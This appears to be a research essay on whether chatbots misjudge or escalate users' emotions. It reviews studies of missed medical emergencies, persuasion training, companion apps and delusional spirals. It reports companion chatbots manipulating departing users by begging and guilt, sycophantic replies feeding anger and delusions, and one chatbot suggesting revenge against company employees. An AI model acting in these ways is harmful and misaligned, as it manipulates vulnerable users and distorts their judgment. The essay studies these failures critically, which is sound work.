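### Missed emergencies and false alarms

A chatbot may underrate an emergency because it fails to recognise the danger, or because it recognises the danger and still sets too high a bar for recommending urgent care. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separated these by asking models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. If missing an emergency is R times as bad as an unnecessary visit, a model should recommend the visit whenever the probability exceeds

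1 ÷ (1 + R)

If missing an emergency is as bad as raising a false alarm, a warning is justified when the chance of an emergency is above 50 per cent. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 9 per cent. By the same rule, a 2 per cent chance of a major earthquake would justify a warning if missing the earthquake were more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, ranked patients well by how likely they were to need emergency care. When they told it that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They conclude that much of ChatGPT Health's failure came from an unstated preference for avoiding false alarms. This is plausible but not certain, because they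 could not test the product itself, and a high threshold for recommending emergency care does not explain all the emergencies it missed.

Chatbots can also recommend care too soon. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on 269 stages of conversations in which patients gradually reveal their symptoms. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5 per cent of the time, even when instructed to be brief, safe and practical.

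### Reassuring anxious users

Reassurance can also harm people whose fear is excessive. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have distressing intrusive thoughts and feel driven to do things that relieve the distress, such as asking others whether a fear is true. The relief is temporary, and asking tends to make the disorder worse over time.

Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, read 100 posts about AI in an online forum for people with OCD. In 31 of them, people described using AI compulsively, for example to seek reassurance, confess or make decisions. One person now took questions to ChatGPT instead of to friends, who thought the person was getting better. Another found ChatGPT harder to give up than a search engine because it would answer any question in detail. The posts were not a random sample and only one researcher coded them, so they can't show how common this is.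 Some people said the reassurance helped, and one reported that ChatGPT eventually refused to give more.

The fears were mostly greater than the facts merited and the answers may have been true, so this is not deflation. But it shows that bringing an emotion closer to its fitting intensity for an hour can make it less fitting in the long run. More caution is not the solution either. *Position* (2025) describes two AI search tools whose answers to a user worried about complications from a medical procedure could needlessly feed health anxiety.

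A chatbot may not know whether a user with a racing heart is having a panic attack or a heart attack. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), a researcher's account of using ChatGPT during panic attacks over three years, notes that one exchange can move from explanation to reassurance to triage as the user adds information.

### Auditing in both directions

Someone who worries that AI systems exaggerate might audit them by penalizing emotional intensity. In an invented example, an auditor asks three chatbots about a bruised knee and about crushing chest pain, then scores each answer from 0 to 5 for how alarming it is. Doctors agree that the bruise merits at most 1.5 and the chest pain at least 3.5.

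| Chatbot | Bruise | Chest pain | Average alarm | Points above the fitting range | Points outside it in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Proportionate | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Alarmist | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the auditor penalizes average alarm, the soothing chatbot scores best, even though it is the most likely to get someone killed. Penalizing only excess is fairer to the proportionate chatbot but still gives the soothing one a perfect score. Training a model on either measure would give a developer no reason to make it take chest pain seriously, and the first measure would discourage doing so. The proportionate chatbot has the best score outright only in the last column.

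The auditor also needs enough serious cases, because the soothing chatbot would pass every version of the audit if she tested only bruises. She may want to count a point of missing alarm about chest pain more heavily than a point of excess alarm about a bruise, for the same reason that doctors tolerate false alarms. How much more heavily depends on how bad each mistake is, which the intensity scores don't measure.

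## Whether language models built to persuade escalate emotion

Nobody had asked the chatbots that underrated emergencies to make patients more or less afraid. There is a more specific reason to expect disproportionate emotion from a language model built to persuade, because a message that makes people feel more may also persuade more of them.

People seem to write on this assumption. Matthew Rocklage, Derek Rucker and Loran Nordgren tested it in a 2018 study, which the Association for Psychological Science's *People Use Emotion to Persuade, Even When It Could Backfire* describes. In one experiment, they showed 1,285 people a product from Amazon and asked for a five-star review. Some had to persuade readers to buy it, and others only had to describe its good points. The persuasive reviews were no more positive, but they used more emotional words, such as "thrilling". People trying to persuade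 also used more emotional words while memorising an eight-digit number, which left them little attention for planning, and when writing for "rational" thinkers, with whom emotional appeals can backfire.

The researchers scored the words in the reviews, so they measured how much emotion the reviews displayed. The extra emotion came from the writers' goal rather than from the products, but it was not necessarily excessive, since more than one level of enthusiasm may suit a good product.

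Language models learned to write largely from human text, so they might have picked up the same habit. They can add emotion on request, as they did to the fallacious arguments about ferrets and K-pop. It is less clear whether they add it in ordinary conversation, when someone tells them to be persuasive without mentioning emotion, or when developers train them on what persuades.

### Ordinary advice

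In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in conversations where nobody had asked for persuasion. They turned posts from four Reddit forums, including ones on politics and mental health, into opening questions. Five models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then talked with simulated users, and another model labelled the techniques in each reply.

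The models appealed to logic in 68.9 per cent of their replies, compared with 22.6 per cent for people who had answered the same posts on Reddit. People appealed to negative emotions such as fear 10.3 percentage points more often than the models did, and only people made threats. On this evidence, a model's unprompted advice relies less on alarming the reader than popular human advice does.

In conversations about mental health, the models offered encouragement in 53.1 per cent of replies, compared with 19.6 per cent overall, and appealed more to positive emotions. The labels don't distinguish encouragement that relieves disproportionate despair from encouragement that plays down a serious problem.

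The labels also don't record how strong an appeal is. A reply that mentions a mild worry and one that predicts catastrophe each count as one appeal to negative emotion. The labelling model found at least one persuasive technique in all but three of 7,657 replies, so the list of techniques must cover a lot of ordinary explanation. The human replies were the most upvoted comments on each post, which may be more emotional than what people usually write.

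When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be as persuasive as possible, appeals to logic rose to 77.4 per cent, and replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell by 17.6 points to 3.7 per cent. These figures don't show how much emotion the arguments expressed.

### Selling books

Models can also show a lot of enthusiasm when selling something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive after the experiment. Some used a search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

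When a chatbot was instructed to steer people towards sponsored books, 61.2 per cent of people chose one. The figure was 26.8 per cent when the chatbot only listed those books first, and 22.4 per cent when a search page listed them first.

The researchers then checked the persuasive chatbots' book descriptions for "positive amplification", meaning superlatives, intensifiers, directives or emotional language that made a book sound more appealing than its catalogue description warranted. This language was 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the others. Caveats or warnings were 55 points more common for the other books, and flat, perfunctory descriptions were 42 points more common.

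This label comes close to a measure of proportion because the word "warranted" compares the chatbot's enthusiasm with the evidence it had about the book. But that evidence was a catalogue description, which is often a publisher's advertising, so a chatbot could match the description and still be too enthusiastic. The label also covers several things besides emotion, and it records only whether the language went too far, not by how much.

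The random choice of sponsored books provides better evidence. On average, those books merited no more enthusiasm than the others, so their quality cannot explain the 96-point difference. The chatbots must have oversold the sponsored books, undersold the rest, or both. The instruction seems to have caused the difference, because a chatbot without it described the two groups in almost the same language.

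It is less clear that the enthusiasm sold books. Nearly every sponsored description contained it, so Salvi and colleagues had few unenthusiastic ones for comparison. The best predictors of someone choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them. The chatbots varied their tactics between conversations, so these tactics may not have caused the choices. Still, a persuader may gain at least as much by reducing interest in the alternatives as by increasing interest in the product.

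The researchers offered everyone a dollar in place of the book, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book in every version of the experiment, with no significant differences. If the superlatives had made people much keener on their books, more would probably have turned down the dollar. The researchers did not ask people how excited they were.

These models date from late 2025, and the researchers tested them in January and February 2026. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may behave differently when selling.

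### What a reward for changing minds favours

A developer who wants a persuasive model can also train it on a score. The simplest score is how far a message moves its reader:

reward = attitude after the message − attitude before it

This formula has no term for emotion, truth or proportion, so training will strengthen whatever moves readers most. Suppose the campaigner against closing the emergency department uses such a model to write a leaflet, and the one remaining paragraph could contain either five new facts or one heartbreaking story. If each fact moves readers by 0.3 points on a 100-point scale, the five facts move them by 1.5 points in total, and the story earns a higher reward only if it moves them by more than that.

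Which paragraph is more persuasive depends largely on the readers. Residents who know little about the closure can learn a lot from five facts, but those who have followed the dispute for months have already heard them, and a story may be the only thing that still moves them. Facts will also be less persuasive to readers who are too tired or hurried to take them in.

However, a factual claim can also be emotionally intense. "The closure will kill someone every week" is both checkable and terrifying. Rewarding a model for changing minds can therefore lead it to raise readers' fear through factual claims, including false ones. If the developer also penalized false claims, the model could still choose the most frightening true ones.

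In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used a reward to train a small model, drawing on a theory called Bayesian persuasion. In that theory, the audience knows how the persuader decides what to reveal and revises its beliefs according to the laws of probability. With such a perfectly rational audience, the reward would favour only careful selection of facts.

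The burglar-alarm company illustrates the theory. Suppose 30 per cent of streets are unsafe, and residents buy an alarm if they think there is at least a 50 per cent chance that theirs is one of them. Nobody buys if the company tells them nothing, and 30 per cent buy if it publishes an accurate survey of every street. The company sells more alarms with a survey that labels all the unsafe streets and three in seven of the safe ones "high risk". The label covers 60 per cent of streets, half of which are unsafe, so everyone living on a labelled street has just enough reason to buy.

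The company has doubled its sales without emotional language, which wouldn't affect residents who respond only to evidence. If fear rises in proportion to perceived risk, their average fear hasn't increased. Sixty per cent of residents now think the chance is 50 per cent and the rest know they are safe, so the average perceived risk is still 30 per cent. The company could raise average fear only if residents didn't know how it assigns the labels, or if they responded to tone.

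Real audiences include many such people, but a model may not train on them. Cheng and You used another language model as the audience. This training teaches a model what persuades the simulated readers, so if they respond less to tone than people do, the model will learn less about exploiting tone.

### Models trained on what persuades

In the largest test, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

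The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Two psychological strategies, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing, did worse than the bare instruction. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, the figure used in the leaflet example.

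*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, an article from the American think tank AEI, contrasts emotional campaign messages with chatbots that persuade through calm, evidence-based conversation. But Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims and did not measure how calm the conversations were. A model that recited 25 alarming statistics would score very high for information and might still frighten its listener. None of the study's eight instructions was purely emotional, though one asked for storytelling.

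The researchers also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's attitude would move. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one predicted to persuade most. With two freely available models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points. The conversations contained 1.15 more claims on average, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. With commercial models, the average gain was only 0.63 points.

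So when Hackenburg and colleagues rewarded attitude change, they got replies with more claims. Their method may have left little room for emotion to increase, though, because the software chose only among replies to the same instruction. It never compared a reply from a model told to inform with one from a model told to tell stories.

The loss of accuracy could lead to disproportionate emotion if the false claims exaggerate a danger, but the researchers did not report whether the errors made situations sound worse or better. Telling a model to fabricate information made more of its claims false but did not make it detectably more persuasive, so the errors may be a side effect of making many claims.

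Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tried to separate the effects of different types of training. They first trained a small model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed people's minds more than the other. In the study, 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues.

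Training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over conspiracy training alone. The last stage, the closest to a reward for persuasive success, added only 0.03, which was not significant. It reused arguments from the stage before, so the model may have had little left to learn. The researchers measured only attitudes, so even the successful stage could have worked through better reasons, stronger feeling or both.

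The evidence that looks most like escalation comes from *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). El and Zou trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each task, a simulated audience of 20 characters chose between two messages, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. A stronger model then checked the results for problems such as disinformation.

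Populist rhetoric became slightly more common after training, rising from 26.7 to about 30 per cent of one model's campaign messages and from 23.0 to between 24 and 25 per cent of the other's. In one example, the untrained model's message described a candidate as a "defender of our Constitution", while the trained versions' messages attacked "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. The later wording is more hostile and describes a greater threat, but the researchers selected this example. Populism is also a type of content, which sets ordinary people against a supposed enemy, rather than a strength of emotion.

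In another example, the models wrote posts about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, that killed at least 78 people. The untrained version called the explosion "deadly", and the trained versions used "devastating" and "brutal". These words are more intense, but the bombing merits them. One trained version also gave the death toll as 80, which is false but hardly changes how much horror is fitting.

Disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7 to as much as 4.8 per cent for one model and fell from 7.8 to as little as 5.5 per cent for the other. El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons. It is therefore uncertain whether the more populist messages would persuade voters.

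Experiments on persuasion usually pay people to read or talk. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that outside experiments, the difficult part is getting people's attention. Statistics can't persuade people who scroll past them. Rewarding a model for clicks or time spent could therefore favour emotional intensity, even where rewarding it for changing minds favours facts.

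### Companion apps that ask users to stay

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more when people talk longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations with each of six popular apps, a language model chatted briefly and then said it was leaving.

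In five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies used emotional manipulation to delay the user. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. In some replies the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon, in some it implied that it would suffer, and in some it role-played physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes mental wellbeing, produced no such replies, so companion chatbots don't have to behave this way.

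The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent it a goodbye message. The chatbot's reply varied at random, and people could leave or keep talking.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes them a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it needs them and begs them not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
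| Protests that they are leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Role-plays grabbing them by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

De Freitas and colleagues also measured aroused emotion by asking people how angry, guilty and curious they had felt when they read the reply. They asked, too, whether people had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because many wrote a quick rebuke and left. Guilt and expected enjoyment explained none of the effects.

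The begging reply displays intense distress about the end of a 15-minute chat. Unless the chatbot can suffer, a user who feels guilty about leaving has the wrong emotion, not just too much of a fitting one. A user annoyed by the imaginary grab may be reacting proportionately. The researchers did not ask how much of any emotion the replies merited.

A company that trained its chatbot to maximise time in the app would do best with the hint, which shows hardly any emotion. But begging also kept people longer than a polite goodbye did, so this training could favour begging where the hint was unavailable or had stopped working.

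A reward that covered a longer period might discourage both. In the final experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. The audit cannot show whether the companies trained their chatbots on engagement, told them to delay users or simply offered characters with melodramatic personalities.

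### Which intensity the researchers measured

Most of these researchers measured whether people changed their minds or their behaviour, which doesn't show how much emotion was involved.

| Study | What models were doing | Displayed intensity | Aroused emotion | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poungpeth and colleagues | Giving advice, with and without an instruction to persuade | Only whether emotional appeals appeared | Not measured | Not measured |
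| Salvi and colleagues | Selling books on instruction | Only whether amplifying language appeared | Not measured | Partly, against a catalogue description |
| Cheng and You | Persuading a simulated audience after training | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Arguing about politics, with and without persuasion training | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
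| Dalmiere and colleagues | Arguing about politics after training | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| El and Zou | Competing for a simulated audience after training | Only whether populist rhetoric appeared | Not measured | Not measured |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Replying to farewells | Only which tactic appeared | Anger, guilt, curiosity and expected enjoyment | Not measured |

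A more direct test would compare a model before and after training it to change readers' attitudes. Both versions would write about incidents of known severity, as the two newspapers did about the town's water, and readers would report how strongly they felt. If only the trained version left readers more frightened of an hour of cloudy tap water than the incident merits, the training would have taught the model to amplify fear.

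## Whether long chatbot conversations escalate emotion

A chatbot, unlike a leaflet, can change what it says as its reader becomes more emotional. Suppose Dana tells a chatbot about the meeting, and it replies that her colleague's behaviour was outrageous. She writes back angrier, and its next reply condemns the colleague more strongly. After an hour she may be far angrier than the omission merits, even though no single reply changed her feelings much.

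A chatbot could contribute to this escalation by mirroring Dana, answering in the emotional tone and strength she has just shown. It could also validate her anger, which can mean either acknowledging that she is upset or agreeing that she is right to be that upset. A chatbot could calmly tell Dana that it makes sense to be annoyed without endorsing her fury.

### A simple model of the loop

Mirroring doesn't always make an excessive emotion grow, because people also calm down between messages. A simple model illustrates this, with invented numbers:

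excess after the next turn = (r + kg) × excess now

The excess is how far the user's emotion is above its fitting intensity. If the chatbot returned none of the excess, a share r would remain at the next turn. The chatbot returns a share g of the excess in its reply, and the user takes up a share k of what it returns. The excess grows if r + kg is more than 1.

Suppose r is 0.8 and k is 0.3. The omission merits anger of 10 out of 100, and Dana starts at 30, so her excess is 20.

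| Share of the excess returned (g) | Change per turn | Excess after ten turns | Dana's anger after ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (1) | × 1.1 | About 2.6 times as large | 62 |
| Half (0.5) | × 0.95 | About 0.6 times as large | 22 |
| None (0) | × 0.8 | About 0.1 times as large | 12 |

With these numbers, the excess grows if the chatbot mirrors more than two-thirds of it. If Dana cooled faster, so that r was 0.6, her anger would subside even if the chatbot mirrored all of the excess.

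A chatbot that returns none of the excess can still acknowledge the 10 points of her anger that the omission merits. The equation also applies when someone feels too little. If someone is too calm about a serious wrong and the chatbot is equally calm, they may become calmer still.

The model leaves out a lot, including that anger can't grow forever and that people get bored and leave. The companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited did try to delay people who were leaving. The model also assumes that the chatbot responds only to the latest message.

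### Logs of delusional spirals

The most detailed records of escalating conversations come from people harmed by them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Many of these users had come to believe that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made a great scientific discovery with its help. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed moderately well with people's.

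The chatbots often echoed the feelings users expressed. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. The researchers found 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others. The chatbot acknowledged the feelings behind these thoughts in about 60 per cent of cases and discouraged violence in about 17 per cent. It sometimes encouraged violence, though the paper gives the share as a third in one place and 17 per cent in another. One man believed that an AI company had killed his chatbot girlfriend and wanted to kill its employees. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge if he still wanted to.

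His rage might have been proportionate if the murder had been real, so the main problem was the false belief, which the chatbot accepted and a calmer tone would not have corrected.

These logs can't show how often spirals happen. The users had all reported harm, many belonged to a support group, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. Anyone who received similar replies and calmed down would not have been in the sample.

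Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same project to estimate who influenced whom. They noted whether each message endorsed a delusion and tested how well earlier messages predicted later ones. The table gives the strength of influence in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. A half-life is the number of turns it takes a message's influence to halve.

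| Influence | Immediate strength | Half-life in turns | Average across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon faded. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence on average, because it kept producing new delusional messages before the effect of the previous one had worn off. The chatbot was therefore staying consistent with its own earlier messages as well as mirroring the user.

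Escalation becomes easier if, in the simple model, each reply also carries over half the excess in the chatbot's previous reply. With half mirroring, Dana's excess then grows to about 1.8 times its original size in ten turns, whereas without the carryover it shrank to 0.6 times.

A model that included the chatbot's influence on users fitted the logs much better than one that left it out. This is evidence of a loop, but it shows only that one party's messages help to predict the other's. A user's worsening illness, for example, could make both sides' messages more delusional. The labels also measure beliefs rather than emotion, and someone can endorse a delusion calmly.

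There is experimental evidence that a model's earlier replies can intensify the emotion in its later ones. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) gave a language model impossible puzzles and kept telling it that its answers were wrong. By the fifth turn, about 80 per cent of its replies scored 5 or more for displayed frustration. When the researchers hid its earlier replies from it, the figure was about 14 per cent. When they replaced the criticism with neutral messages such as "Continue", frustration stopped rising from turn to turn.

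### The update that fuelled anger

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had made ChatGPT too eager to please. As well as flattering people, it was "fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions" in ways the company had not intended.

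Part of the suspected cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A furious user may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that takes her side, even if it leaves her feeling worse by the end of the week.

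OpenAI did not catch the problem in its usual tests. Users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company released it even though some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI was already studying mirroring but did not yet check for it before a release.

OpenAI had good reason not to exaggerate this failure, so its admission is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a chatbot that feeds anger. But the company didn't report how many people became angrier, or by how much. It also could not say how much the thumbs-up reward contributed, because it had combined several changes.

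### Ordinary supportive conversations

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) analysed 131,484 conversations in which people sought support such as advice, counselling or company. In conversations with at least six messages from the user, software compared the tone of the user's first three messages with that of the last three, on a scale from very negative to very positive. On average, the last three were slightly more positive.

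This is evidence against the idea that supportive conversations usually make people feel worse, but the average can improve even if a few conversations do harm. If 95 conversations in 100 improved by 0.1 and five worsened by 0.5, the average would improve by 0.07. Anthropic also left out the reinforcement of delusions and extreme patterns of use, where spirals seem most likely.

Some of the improvement may occur because, as Anthropic points out, users often describe a problem first and then discuss it in more neutral language. A more positive tone also doesn't necessarily mean less anger. If the chatbot told Dana that her colleague was a monster, she might reply, "Thank you, finally someone understands", and software would probably score that as an improvement.

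Claude resisted something the user had said or asked for in fewer than 10 per cent of these supportive conversations. Anthropic, which makes Claude, later looked for sycophancy directly. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports sycophancy in 9 per cent of guidance conversations overall but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. One sign Anthropic looked for was praise out of proportion to an idea's merit. Researchers could similarly check whether a chatbot's indignation is out of proportion to what the user says happened.

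### Experiments on approval and warmth

Researchers have to assign a chatbot's approval at random to find out whether it changes people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, did this in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

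People who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving one, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again, which could keep a feedback loop going for longer.

The researchers did not report how angry anyone was. Someone who becomes surer that she was in the right will probably resent the other person more, but that is an inference. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. The researchers compared people only at the end, so the results can't show whether conviction grew from one round to the next.

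Nobody had established who was right in these real conflicts, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The other two experiments are better on this point because they used invented conflicts based on posts whose authors were in the wrong, according to Reddit users. Approval again made people surer that they were right.

In one of those experiments, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. Warmth made no significant difference to how right people thought they were or to their willingness to make amends. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained models on replies rewritten to express empathy and validate the user's feelings. The rewriting was supposed to leave every fact unchanged, but the trained models became less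 reliable and more sycophantic. The two results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues changed the tone and kept the verdict the same, whereas training for warmth seems to change the verdict too. A friendly tone may be fairly harmless in itself but hard to train without also training the model to agree.

Two experiments measured negative feelings directly, and neither found escalation. Wang (2026), in *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation*, asked 380 adults in China to recall a recent disappointment or frustration and discuss it with GPT-5.5 for three turns. The chatbot acknowledged everyone's feelings, then either helped them reinterpret the event and choose something to do about it, or soothed them and offered to be there whenever they needed it. Both groups felt much better afterwards, by about the same amount. There was no comparison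 group that didn't talk to a chatbot, so some of the relief may have come from time passing. But *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes an experiment in which venting to a chatbot relieved the more agitated kinds of bad feeling better than journaling did.

When participants in Wang's experiment later faced another upsetting situation without the chatbot, those it had helped to reinterpret events recovered better, while those it had soothed felt a greater need for it. Reassurance could therefore calm people in each conversation but also lead them to return for many more.

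A three-turn conversation about a mild disappointment is a weak test of what happens over months. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomized trial by OpenAI and MIT. The trial measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, but not whether anyone's anger or fear became excessive.

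### Friends who go over the same problem

People got into similar loops with each other long before chatbots. Psychologists call it co-rumination when friends or partners keep discussing a problem, going over its causes and dwelling on how bad it feels. According to *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being*, studies fairly consistently link it to both closer relationships and more negative emotion. *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents' Social Networks* notes that some adolescents mainly benefit from co-rumination, while others become more anxious or depressed, and sometimes their best friends do too.

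This may happen even if the listener doesn't join in. *The daily relations of co-rumination and perseverative cognition* distinguishes co-rumination from verbal rumination, in which someone keeps bringing up a problem but the listener doesn't encourage it. In earlier research, people brooded a lot after verbal rumination whether the support they received was good or poor. If so, Dana could still go over the insult every night with a chatbot that never mirrored her.

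A friend eventually gets tired, changes the subject or goes to bed. She may also know the colleague and doubt that he meant any harm. A chatbot is available at any hour and usually knows only what Dana has told it. But it need not become upset itself, which removes one way two friends can make each other more upset.

*Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) also suggests that a calm response helps. In the buyer-seller disputes it studied, anger escalated when sellers answered buyers' anger with their own and tended to fade when the sellers stayed calm. But those buyers were angry with the person they were talking to, whereas Dana is angry with someone else. If the chatbot is too calm, she may feel that it has taken his side.

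*An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* found that messages helping people see an event differently reduced their distress, while purely emotional support had about the same effect as no message. People felt slightly closer to whoever sent the emotional support, but that difference could be chance. If it is real, a chatbot trained on users' approval could learn to offer emotional support even when helping users see the event differently would reduce their distress more.

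### Multi-turn tests and remedies

Newer safety tests cover whole conversations. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 30 types of vulnerable user, such as a person with mania who wants help with a risky plan. The model held 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, and another model rated the chatbots' replies. Concerning behaviour by the chatbots increased as conversations went on, most steeply with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Newer chatbots generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no concerning behaviour.

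The simulated users were trying to provoke a failure and stopped when they thought they had succeeded, so some of the increase may result from the test's design. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) also used simulated patients. In its therapy sessions, co-rumination seemed to be the main cause of severe breakdowns. One patient compared depression to a flooded mine, and the AI therapist argued at length about swimming and tunnels instead of attending to the patient. Chatbots can evidently co-ruminate, but these simulations don't show how a person would have reacted.

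Weilnhammer and colleagues found that intervening when a conversation first began to escalate reduced the risk. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, which makes sense if its earlier messages keep a spiral going. Starting a new conversation might help for the same reason, but one user in the logs kept pasting in a message that restored the chatbot's old personality. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse.

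None of this work tested whether the remedies also weaken justified anger. The simulated users in Weilnhammer and colleagues' SIM-VAIL audit had psychiatric vulnerabilities, and none simply had a serious grievance. A chatbot that calmed everyone down could do well on such a test, yet it might weaken Ruth's anger about the false report by telling her to consider how stressed her colleague must have been.

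Some remedies carry less of this risk than others. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots should not express love for users or claim to be sentient, and such a rule would not affect justified anger. Encouraging people to reinterpret events is riskier. Dana would benefit from considering that the omission might have been careless, but Ruth may have understood the false report correctly the first time. A chatbot could instead ask what happened and how the user knows, and then acknowledge any anger the answers justify.

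As anger rises over a conversation, it may also become more proportionate. Suppose Ruth begins by saying, "These things happen." As she describes the omission, the stolen analysis and the false report, she sees how badly the man has treated her, and by the tenth message she is furious. Software that tracked only her tone would record an escalation like Dana's.
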